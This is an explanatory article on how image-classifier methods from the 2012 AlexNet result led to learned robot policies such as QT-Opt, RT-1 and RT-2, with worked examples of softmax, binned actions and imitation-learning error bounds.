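# From image classifiers to general-purpose humanoid robots: how fast progress was and what people had forecast

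## What is an image classifier, and what is a general-purpose humanoid robot?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "leopard", "grille" or "cherry". A general-purpose humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, a head and two arms, designed to do many different tasks with the same body and largely the same software. In 2012 a classifier won an image-labelling contest by a wide margin, and the result changed computer vision within about two years. By 2026 networks descended from that classifier let robots fold laundry, tidy unfamiliar rooms and run faster than people, but robots still handle objects slowly, and unreliably outside controlled settings.

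A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. A classifier turns a grid of pixels into label probabilities, and a robot's network can turn the same grid into motor commands. Unlike a wrong label, which has no effect on the next photograph, a wrong movement changes what the robot's camera records next and may break something.

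### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (for red, green and blue). The classifiers of 2012 were convolutional neural networks, which process this grid in layers using filters, or small blocks of weights. Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of university course notes, uses the first layer of the 2012 contest winner as an example. That layer has 96 filters. Each covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, then adds up the products and a constant. A large total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation, until it has a 55 by 55 map of where the pattern occurs in the picture.

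A filter uses the same weights at every position, on the assumption that an edge worth detecting in one corner of an image is also worth detecting in another. Sharing weights this way reduces the numbers the layer has to learn from about 105.7 million to 34,944, according to Stanford CS231n.

The filters start as random numbers, and training turns those in the first layer into detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. Later layers apply their filters to the maps from the layer before, so they combine simpler patterns into more complex ones, such as a honeycomb or a wheel. Between layers, the network replaces negative values with zero and, at some points, shrinks the maps. The last layers use all the numbers from the layer before them and produce one score for each label.

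These scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $o_j$ is the score of label $j$, its probability is

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works through a case with three labels. Suppose that for some photograph the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials add up to about 13.09, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities:

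| Label | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability | Loss if this label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 2.27 |

The probabilities over the list always add up to one, so if this classifier is given a picture of a tractor, it will still divide the full probability between cat, chicken and dog. The network is also not necessarily right 69% of the time when it outputs 0.69; someone has to check that on new pictures.

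The last column of the table holds the cross-entropy loss, the number that training tries to lower:

$$L = -\sum_j y_j \ln \hat{y}_j = -\ln \hat{y}_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others, so only the correct label's term in the sum is nonzero. If the photograph shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about six times as large. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so confident mistakes get the largest losses.

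Training reduces the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of mistakes. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so counting them doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The cross-entropy loss responds to every tiny change. Its slope with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the correct value. For the chicken photograph, the slopes are +0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and +0.10 for dog. A training step pushes the chicken score up and the other two down in those proportions, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed. Training repeats this many times over a large set of labelled pictures, and the same procedure also works for inputs other than photographs and outputs other than labels.

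### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, with more than 14 million by 2014. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest using part of the collection, which they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. The programs then labelled test photographs whose correct labels the organizers kept secret. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if one of them matched the organizers' label. The organizers allowed five because a photograph often contains several things, but their records named only one.

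The winning programs in the first two years failed on 28.2% and 25.8% of the test pictures. They measured features that researchers had designed by hand, such as local patterns of light and dark, and learned only the last step from data. In 2012 the best program of this older type, from the University of Tokyo, failed on 26.2%. The list of labels had changed somewhat from year to year, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the older approach does not seem to have been improving much.

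The 2012 winner, a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had entered it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger release of ImageNet. Five networks trained only on the contest's data had an error rate of 16.4%. A single network had 18.2%, which was still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's error rate.

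AlexNet had five layers of filters, three final layers and 60 million weights. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, going through the training pictures about 90 times. A network that large can memorize its examples and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To reduce overfitting, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and randomly switched off about half the units in two of the layers for each training example.

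Researchers took so much notice partly because the method was old and out of favour. In a prologue added when their paper was republished, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most people in the field believed that such a system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. Backpropagation dated from the 1980s, and in the Toronto team's view it had lacked only labelled data and computing power. This is the winners' account, but the competition entries support it. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point", and in 2013 the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks. That year's winner reduced the error to 11.7%, and the 2014 winner almost halved that.

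The 2012 paper also contains an informal forecast that its results would improve simply with faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. This held up well for labelling photographs. It was less certain to hold for robots, because the web had millions of photographs but no comparable collection of recordings of robot arm movements.

### What the words mean when applied to robots

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers can write one by hand, but in the work that builds on AlexNet the policy is a neural network. Manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects, as distinct from walking or driving. A humanoid robot has a torso, a head and two arms. It may stand on legs, but people now often use the term for robots with a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base too. "General-purpose" describes what a robot is meant for. No test certifies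 that a robot is general-purpose, and a maker can use the term for one that has so far done only a few tasks.

How general a robot really is depends on generalization, meaning success with something that was not in the training data. The word covers several achievements of very different difficulty. Take a robot that has learned to load mugs into the dishwasher of one laboratory kitchen:

- **New object:** it loads a mug of a shape that it has never handled, in the same kitchen.
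- **New room:** it loads mugs in a home where nobody collected training data.
- **New task:** it wipes the counter when someone asks, although no training example showed wiping.

A robot can handle an unfamiliar mug but still fail when it is moved to a new kitchen. AlexNet was tested on new photographs of things with familiar labels, which is closest to testing a robot on new objects. A classifier has no equivalent of a new task, because it can only output labels on its list. Robots are usually measured by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task as defined, without help.

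Whether a robot works "without help" depends on who controls it. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance, for example with a headset and hand controllers. Companies use teleoperation to get work done, and researchers use it to record training examples. A robot acts autonomously when its own policy determines its movements, though on film this can look identical to teleoperation.

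Self-driving cars fall between the two. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, during which Waymo's robot taxis stood still and blocked intersections. Waymo explained that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but that they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first, and these requests had piled up. In other words, a person was looking at the camera images and telling the car what to do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, keeps a separate category for technologies that appear to work on their own but rely on people whose role the companies don't disclose. A claim that a robot is autonomous therefore means little without a figure for how often a person stepped in.

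### Robots at the starting point

When AlexNet won, most working robots were factory arms that followed a script. An engineer guides such an arm through a series of positions, and the controller stores them and replays them all day, quickly and precisely. This works because the factory brings every part to the same place in the same orientation. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, a purely scripted arm still welds where it was programmed to and misses the part. Laboratories had more flexible machines, including a robot at Berkeley that very slowly folded towels in 2010.

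The best public record of what humanoids could do is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Department's research agency set up after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Disaster sites are full of doors, ladders and tools made for people, which was the argument for building robots of roughly human shape. At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, perform a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs.

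Team KAIST of South Korea won. Its robot, DRC-HUBO, completed all eight tasks in an official time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds, and only two of the other 22 teams completed them all. DRC-HUBO could kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs, so it avoided much of the walking that its rivals struggled with. Robots fell while getting out of the vehicle, at the door, in the rubble and on the stairs, and footage of the falls became better known than the result.

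The robots in the challenge were only partly autonomous. Operators out of sight of the course chose what the robots did next and often pointed out the objects. DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link so that operators could not steer every joint by hand. The challenge also required little generalization, because teams knew every task except the surprise one beforehand and had practised them on mock-ups. Most of the software was still hand-written, three years after the ImageNet result.

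### Moravec's paradox

Few roboticists would have found the falls surprising. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had described the pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility".

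Moravec's explanation was that animals have been under evolutionary pressure to see, move and stay alive for hundreds of millions of years, and the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain are the result. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and he thought people were not yet very good at it. It feels hard because it takes conscious effort, while picking up a cup feels easy because the effort is unconscious. People who judge a task by how hard it feels will therefore expect robots to pick up a cup long before they can prove a theorem. Anyone who accepted Moravec's argument expected physical skill to be among the last abilities robots would gain.

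Moravec's paradox implies an order of progress but gives no dates, though Moravec offered some elsewhere. AlexNet complicates the paradox because perception is on Moravec's list of hard things, and the network learned a good part of it from examples in under a week. One could conclude that movement could be learned the same way, or that labelling still photographs had always been the easy part of perception.

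Expert forecasts in the following years did not fully support either view. In a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), machine-learning researchers expected machines to outdo people at high-school essays by 2026 but not at surgery until 2053. This fits Moravec's order, but they also expected machines to outdo people at retail work (2031) well before writing a bestselling book (2049). Brooks still expects dexterous robot hands to come late, and predicts that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

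## How did a network that labels images come to move a robot?

A network that labels photographs needs only modest changes to produce movements. Its layers of filters can stay, and its output numbers can represent motor commands, or the chance that a grasp will work, instead of object labels. Training data were the bigger obstacle. Nobody can look at a picture of a table and write down the correct turning force for each joint of a robot's arm, the way most people can write "leopard" under a photograph. Between 2015 and 2022 research groups found several ways around this problem, most of which turned choosing a movement into a classification problem.

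### Reusing a classifier's filters

A visuomotor policy turns camera images into motor commands. Levine, Finn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained such policies for the PR2, a two-armed research robot on a wheeled base (*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, 2015). The network received a colour image along with the arm's position and speed, and 20 times a second it set the torque, or turning force, at each of the arm's seven joints. Engineers had usually used a vision program to estimate where the object was and a separate controller to move the arm there. The team wanted to know whether training both parts together would work better.

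The team copied only the first layer of filters from a 2014 ImageNet classifier and trained the rest of the network themselves. The edge and colour detectors in that layer are as useful for locating a bottle as for labelling one. The whole network had about 92,000 weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Its small size suited the data, since the team had only about 1,000 images for the initial training of the vision layers.

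The later layers of a classifier discard something that a robot needs. They shrink the maps of filter responses, which helps a leopard get the same label wherever it stands in the picture, but an arm has to reach the place where the bottle is. The team therefore left out the shrinking and added a step that turns each map into a pair of coordinates. The softmax function, which a classifier applies to its labels, here gives every position $(i, j)$ in the image a probability $s_{ij}$, which is higher where the filter responds more strongly. The network then averages the positions, weighted by these probabilities:

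$$f_x = \sum_{ij} s_{ij}\,x_{ij}, \qquad f_y = \sum_{ij} s_{ij}\,y_{ij}$$

If a filter responds to the corner of a toy, and 90% of the probability falls on column 40 and 10% on column 50, the horizontal coordinate is 41. When the team tested networks on locating a toy cube, the average error was 1.3 cm with this step, compared with 3.7 cm for a more conventional network that shrank its maps.

The network still needed correct torques to learn from. Levine and colleagues had the robot find them using information that it would have only during training. The PR2 typically held the target object, such as the bottle, in its left hand, so the software could calculate exactly where it was. For each of several positions, a simple controller learned the task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error to increase a numerical reward (here, to reduce a penalty). The network then trained on the controllers'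 movements as labelled examples, with the camera image as the input and the torques as the correct output. The team alternated between these two stages, each time adjusting the controllers to behave more like the network. Each task took 156 to 288 five-second trials and three to four hours in total, most of it computation.

The table gives success rates for the four tasks. The last column is for the conventional method, in which one network estimates the object's position and a separately trained controller uses the estimate.

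| Task | Trained together, new positions | Trained together, visual distractions | Separate position estimate, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Put a block into a shape-sorting cube | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 87% | 78% | 18% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 83% | 63% | not reported |

The position estimates were accurate to about a centimetre, but many tasks allowed only a few millimetres of error. In a fairer comparison, the controller received the coordinates produced by the separately trained vision layers instead of a final position estimate. This version succeeded 58% to 88% of the time at new positions, so training everything together added 8 to 25 percentage points, depending on the task.

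The policies worked without a remote operator, but each had learned a single task with the same objects in the same laboratory. The tests changed only the positions and, for the hammer, how the robot held it. There were also few attempts, and the 83% success rate for the bottle cap means 10 out of 12. The policies tended to fail when the background changed drastically or when clutter touched or hid the object. The experiment showed that one network could go from pixels to torques on a physical robot, but it gave much less evidence about whether the robot could cope with anything unfamiliar.

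### Grasping as a classification problem

Pinto and Gupta of Carnegie Mellon University reused far more of a classifier in *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015). They kept all five of AlexNet's layers of filters, with the weights from ImageNet training, and added new final layers with 18 million weights. Their robot, a two-armed Baxter, had to pick objects off a white table with a two-fingered gripper. The gripper always came down from above, so a grasp consisted of a point on the table and an angle for the gripper.

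One option was regression, which trains the network to output the best point and angle directly as numbers. Regression works badly when there are several right answers. For example, if a gripper can hold a cross-shaped toy at 20 degrees or at 110 degrees, a network that minimizes its average error will tend towards 65 degrees, where the fingers may land on the corners and slip. Pinto and Gupta chose classification instead, partly for this reason and partly because convolutional networks were better at classification.

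They divided the possible angles into 18 bins, spaced every 10 degrees from 0 to 170. (A two-fingered gripper is symmetrical, so half a turn covers every distinct grasp angle.) For a small patch of the camera image, the network scored the chance that a grasp at the patch's centre would succeed at each of the 18 angles. To choose a grasp, the software cut many patches out of the image and compared their scores. During data collection it used 800 patches, which gave 14,400 candidate grasps.

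Hand-labelling was a poor way to get training examples, because people tend to mark the handle of a cup and leave out the many other places where a gripper could hold it. Baxter produced the labels itself. It tried a grasp, raised its arm by 20 cm, and used the gripper's force sensor to record whether it was holding anything. Each attempt tested one angle, so training corrected only the network's output for that angle. Baxter made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours, using 150 objects for training. People only had to switch it on and put objects on the table. In the first 40,000 attempts, it grasped at random and succeeded 8% of the time. In another 7,300 attempts, the partly trained network guided the choice of grasp, and the success rate rose to 38%.

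Pinto and Gupta then tested the network on pictures from about 3,000 other grasp attempts, on 15 new objects. On a test balanced between successes and failures, it predicted correctly whether the grasp had worked in 79.5% of cases, compared with 62% for a rule of thumb based on the object's width. To measure what ImageNet had contributed, they also compared two networks before the later rounds of training. The one that started from AlexNet's weights reached 76.9%, and the one that started from random weights reached 64.6%. Learning to label photographs had therefore made the network better at predicting grasps, even though that task involved no object labels.

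The robot's success rate was lower than the accuracy of the predictions. In 150 tries, Baxter picked up new objects 66% of the time and familiar objects in new positions 73% of the time. Some objects were too wide for the gripper, others slipped out, and Baxter's arm was not very precise.

### More arms and more attempts

The following year, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) described a much larger version of the experiment. At Google, between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time made more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. The team included Sergey Levine from the Berkeley project and Alex Krizhevsky, who had entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects in the bins. To check whether a grasp had succeeded, an arm measured whether its fingers had closed completely,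 then dropped whatever it was holding and compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop.

The Google arms corrected their movements as they went, whereas Baxter had chosen a grasp from its pictures and carried it out without adjustment. Their network took the current camera image and a proposed gripper movement, and estimated the probability that making the movement and then closing the fingers would pick something up. It was a classifier with two labels, success and failure, and the team trained it with the same cross-entropy loss as AlexNet.

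To choose a movement, the software drew 64 possibilities at random, scored them with this classifier, kept the best six and drew another 64 close to those. After three rounds, the arm started on the best movement, and the software repeated the search with a new picture two to five times a second. It could therefore adjust if an object rolled away or the arm missed slightly.

The arms succeeded in 80% of attempts on objects that were not in the training data, when each object went back into the bin afterwards. A version that chose its grasp from one picture and didn't look again managed 57%, and a hand-designed system with a depth camera managed 65%. Levine and colleagues also tested how the amount of training data affected the arm's success at emptying a bin. Over 30 attempts, the success rate was about 53% with the first eighth of the data, 63% with a quarter, 75% with half and 83% with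 all of it. The later training attempts were longer and more often successful, so the data had improved in quality as well as quantity, but the results gave little reason to think that more data would stop helping. More of the same data would probably not have helped everywhere, though. All the bins were on flat surfaces, and the team expected the network to do badly on shelves or on a substantially different robot.

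The 2016 network also had no way to value a preparatory movement. It rated a movement by whether closing the fingers at the end would work, so pushing an object into a better position counted for nothing. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, removed this limit with reinforcement learning. The robot received a reward of 1 if it ended up holding an object above a certain height and 0 if it didn't, with a deduction of 0.05 for each step along the way. A convolutional network estimated $Q(s, a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In simplified form, training moves each estimate towards

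$$Q(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a block is wedged between two others, and grabbing it at once works half the time. A push carries a penalty of 0.05 but frees the block, after which the best grasp has a value of 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the push has a value of −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.76, which is more than the 0.5 for grabbing straight away. The trained arms behaved like this, although nobody had programmed them to. They separated blocks before picking one up, knocked over a ketchup bottle that was easier to grasp lying down, and let go of slipping objects to take a better hold.

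Seven arms collected 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, in about 800 robot hours, and then another 28,000 under the control of the latest version of the policy. In a test of 102 attempts per arm, the finished policy picked up objects it had not seen in training 96% of the time. The 2016 method succeeded 78% of the time on the same test. The failure rate had dropped from 22% to 4% in two years, a steeper fall than AlexNet's improvement on its closest rival.

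The gap was narrower when the objects did not go back into the bin. Over the first 20 attempts, QT-Opt succeeded 88% of the time against 72% for the older method, but over 30 attempts the figures were 76% and 72%. The last few objects were usually very small and often got stuck in corners. In all of these tests the arms worked without an operator and the objects were new, but the bins and the task were the same as in training. The task was also simple, because the arm could lift any object and did not have to put it anywhere in particular.

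### Imitation learning, and why small errors accumulate

Random grasping works often enough for a robot to learn from it, and the robot can check the result automatically. Few household tasks have both advantages. Random movements will almost never open a jar, and no simple sensor can detect that a kitchen is tidy. The alternative is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions people recorded in demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, every moment of a demonstration becomes a labelled example, with the camera image as the input and the person's action as the correct answer. A ten-second demonstration with three actions a second gives 30 examples.

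Behavioural cloning is like training an image classifier, except that a policy's mistakes affect its next input. If a robot reaching for a cup drifts two centimetres to the left, its next camera image shows the cup from an angle that may not appear in any demonstration, because the people who recorded them reached straight for the cup. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which moves the arm even further from the positions in the training data.

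Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task takes $T$ steps and that each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in the situations that the demonstrator would have met. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a task, then

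$$J(\text{policy}) \;\le\; J(\text{demonstrator}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can affect up to $T$ steps. The chance that it happens at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the policy never recovers, and every remaining step adds 1 to the total loss.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as 0.01 × 100² = 100. If one error did not make others more likely, it would be $\varepsilon T$, or 1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the upper limit, so a policy that does well on a short movement may fail at a long chore.

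The bound is only an upper limit, and in this example it equals failure at all 100 steps, the worst possible outcome. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of a mistake and a single mistake ruins everything after it, the policy loses about 37 steps on average and completes the whole task without a mistake 37% of the time. Many mistakes are also recoverable. A robot whose arm drifts to the left can often still see the cup and move the arm back, if the training data contain something similar.

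In the same year, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it act, and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached. DAgger adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. The data gradually come to include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. Under the assumptions of the analysis, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. They tested DAgger on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

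The robot projects of 2015 to 2018 all collected training data in situations that their own policies had produced. The Berkeley team repeatedly adjusted its controllers to behave more like the network, and Baxter's network chose many of the robot's later grasps. The clearest measurement of the benefit comes from QT-Opt. Trained on 580,000 stored attempts alone, it succeeded 87% of the time on unseen objects. Adding 28,000 attempts made by the policy during training raised this to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues thought that these attempts had quickly exposed movements that the network rated too highly. Their robots could score their own attempts, whereas DAgger needs an expert to provide the correct action repeatedly, which is slow and awkward when a person has to specify how a robot's arm should move.

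### RT-1: choosing a movement by choosing a label

Researchers at Google, where most of the grasping work had taken place, later tried plain imitation with a lot of data. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) trained a single policy to carry out more than 700 written instructions, such as placing a water bottle upright or opening the top drawer. People gave about 130,000 demonstrations for the training set over 17 months, using 13 robots. Each robot had a wheeled base and one arm with a two-fingered gripper, and worked in mock-ups of office kitchens.

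RT-1 is short for Robotics Transformer 1. A transformer is a type of network that researchers originally designed for text. It processes a sequence of items, called tokens, and learns how strongly each should influence the others. RT-1 goes from a camera image and an instruction to a movement in four steps:

1. A convolutional network called EfficientNet-B3, already trained on ImageNet, processes the six most recent camera images.
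2. A separate language network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which adjusts the layers of the image network. The instruction can therefore affect which features of the image get through.
3. A compression step reduces each image from 81 tokens to 8, which makes 48 tokens for the six images.
4. The transformer processes the 48 tokens and outputs the next movement.

The whole model has 35 million weights, fewer than AlexNet. It had to be small because the team wanted the robot to act three times a second, which left less than a tenth of a second for the network's calculations. Gato, an earlier transformer with 1.2 billion weights, needed 1.9 seconds per action.

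RT-1 most resembles an image classifier in its output. Each action has eleven parts: seven for the arm (three directions, three rotations and the opening of the gripper), three for the base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins, and the network picks a bin the way AlexNet picks a label.

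If the hand's forward movement can range from −100 to +100 mm, a range chosen here for illustration, splitting it into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.8 mm wide. If the person in a demonstration moved the hand forward by 32 mm, the movement falls into bin 169 (31.25 to 32.03 mm), and "bin 169" is the correct label for that camera image. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for photographs. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 256 bins would have a loss of 5.55, while one that gave bin 169 a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. When the robot acts, it moves to the middle of the chosen bin, which adds a rounding error of at most 0.4 mm.

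When distances are treated as labels, cross-entropy penalises a guess of bin 170 as heavily as a guess of bin 1, although one is off by less than a millimetre and the other by 13 cm. The network therefore has to learn from the examples that neighbouring bins mean nearly the same distance. But labels also let it represent two good options at once, as Pinto and Gupta's angle bins could. If half the demonstrators moved the hand to the left of a bowl and half to the right, the network can divide its probability between the two sides, whereas regression would tend to steer the hand into the bowl. Each of the eleven parts has its own list, because a single list of every combination would need more than 10²⁴ entries.

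The team compared RT-1 with a version of Gato cut down to a similar size and with BC-Z, an earlier imitation-learning network, in more than 3,000 trials on physical robots. All three networks trained on the same data, so the differences in the table come from their designs.

| Test | RT-1 | Gato | BC-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 97% | 65% | 72% |
| 21 new instructions | 76% | 52% | 19% |
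| Extra objects lying around | 83% | 43% | 47% |
| New kitchens and counter surfaces | 59% | 35% | 41% |

The 76% success rate is for new instructions that paired familiar actions with familiar objects in combinations absent from the demonstrations. If no demonstration showed a robot picking up an apple, for instance, others showed it picking up other things and doing something else with an apple. This is a real form of generalization, but a weaker one than carrying out a new task such as wiping a counter. The last row comes closest to a test of new rooms, though it also includes known kitchens with a patterned tablecloth. The success rate in that row was 59%, compared with 97% for familiar instructions. In a more realistic trial in an actual office kitchen, RT-1 completed 88% of tasks when the counter and lighting were new, and 50% when there were also unfamiliar objects or places, such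 as the area near a sink.

A robot that succeeds at each instruction 97% of the time is less reliable on a job that requires several. If the failures are independent, it will get through ten instructions in a row about 74% of the time. At 88% per instruction, the figure is about 28%. Errors accumulate across whole instructions, as they do across single movements.

Because data was scarce, Brohan and colleagues also tried adding data from another robot. They used 209,000 successful grasps from the QT-Opt arms, which had a different shape and different controls. RT-1's success at picking objects out of a bin rose from 22% to 39%, while its performance on its original tasks dropped by only two points. Training on the QT-Opt grasps alone gave 0%, so the grasps helped only when combined with demonstrations from the robot being tested.

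RT-1's robots were not humanoids, but its method depends little on the shape of the robot's body. In an undated post, the humanoid maker 1X describes a single network, trained on demonstrations from 30 of its EVE robots, that controlled their arms, grippers, torso, head and driving, updating its commands ten times a second. 1X says that the robots in its video of the results were not teleoperated and that the footage was not sped up, but the post gives no success rates.

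RT-1's image network was pretrained on ImageNet and its language network on text, but all its examples of what to do with an object came from robots. A person would have had to demonstrate something with a toy dinosaur, for example, before the robot could be expected to connect the words "toy dinosaur" with the object. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) describes how Google's follow-up, RT-2, learned from web data as well as robot data.

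## How did robots come to follow instructions and work in unfamiliar rooms?

The web held a huge number of captioned pictures of things that nobody had demonstrated to RT-1, and models trained on those pictures could recognize far more objects than any robot had handled. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tried building the robot's policy from one of these models, so that the policy would start with what the model had learned from the web.

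### RT-2: movements written as text

A vision-language model is a network that takes images and text and answers in text, one token at a time. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, turned two such models into robot policies: PaLI-X, with up to 55 billion weights, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion. (RT-1 had 35 million.) They added no new parts to either network. Instead they rewrote the robot data so that it looked like the question-and-answer examples the models already knew:

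1. The input is a camera image and a question in words, asking what action the robot should take to carry out a given instruction.
2. The answer is a string of eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first marks whether the task is finished, the next six give the gripper's change of position and rotation, and the last gives its opening.
3. Software converts the numbers into a movement, the robot makes it, and the cycle starts again with a new picture.

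Each movement number refers to one of the 256 bins used in RT-1. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team used those. PaLM-E didn't, so the team gave new meanings to its 256 least-used tokens. Training used the same cross-entropy loss as before, since choosing the next token is choosing a label from a very long list.

This kind of network is now known as a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs robot movements.

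Training only on robot data could make the model forget some of what it had learned from the web, so the team mixed web data with robot demonstrations of the kind RT-1 had used. The demonstrations made up about half of the examples for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. The largest model was too big for any computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three movement commands a second.

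Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on physical robots working without an operator. The table compares success rates on the easier and harder versions of each test.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects (easier / harder) | 31% / 43% | 70% / 62% | 84% / 76% |
| New backgrounds (easier / harder) | 71% / 9% | 96% / 48% | 75% / 71% |
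| New surroundings (easier / harder) | 26% / 14% | 63% / 35% | 36% / 33% |
| Average of the new conditions | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that need web knowledge | 17% | 60% | 40% |

The web data helped with unfamiliar things but made no difference on familiar instructions. The "new surroundings" were only a kitchen sink and an office desk, and the success rate at the desk was about one in three.

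The last row covers instructions involving ideas that weren't in any robot demonstration. The robot had to move a banana near the sum of two plus one, push a can to a picture of a named celebrity, or follow an instruction in Spanish. The larger RT-2 carried out 82% of the instructions about symbols but only 46% of those that needed some reasoning.

RT-2 was more than a thousand times the size of RT-1, so the comparison doesn't show whether the web data or the size was responsible. A further experiment separates the two fairly well. A version with 5 billion weights that started from random numbers succeeded in 9% of trials under new conditions. The same network reached 42% when it started from web-trained weights and was then trained only on robot data, and 44% when it was trained on both web and robot data. With 55 billion weights, including web data made more difference, raising the success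 rate from 52% to 63%. Most of the benefit came from the starting weights. PaLM-E's score may be slightly too high, because its original training data included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, although without the movements.

The web data did not give RT-2 any new ways of moving. It could identify which bowl a strawberry belonged in, and it could put the strawberry there because it had been trained on many demonstrations of placing objects. It did badly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, or picking something up by its handle, and when it pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the table.

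### Pooling data from different robots

Robots could learn new movements only from robot data, and no laboratory had much of it, so the obvious remedy was to share it. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, combined 60 existing datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with more than a million recorded attempts. They trained the RT-1 and RT-2 designs on data from nine robot arms, the only data they had at the time of the experiments, and called the resulting models RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

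It was unclear whether this would work, because the arms differed in shape, camera position and control method. The team did little to reconcile these differences beyond keeping one camera view per dataset and expressing each action as seven numbers for the gripper. The same seven numbers could still produce quite different motions on two robots.

Pooling data helped laboratories a lot when they had little of their own. RT-1-X did better than the laboratory's own method on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 1.5 times as high. Where data was already plentiful, pooling made the small network worse. On Google's robot, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time when trained on that robot's data alone. The rate fell to 73% for RT-1-X, which trained on the pooled data, apparently because 35 million weights couldn't absorb it all. The much larger RT-2-X succeeded 91% of the time.

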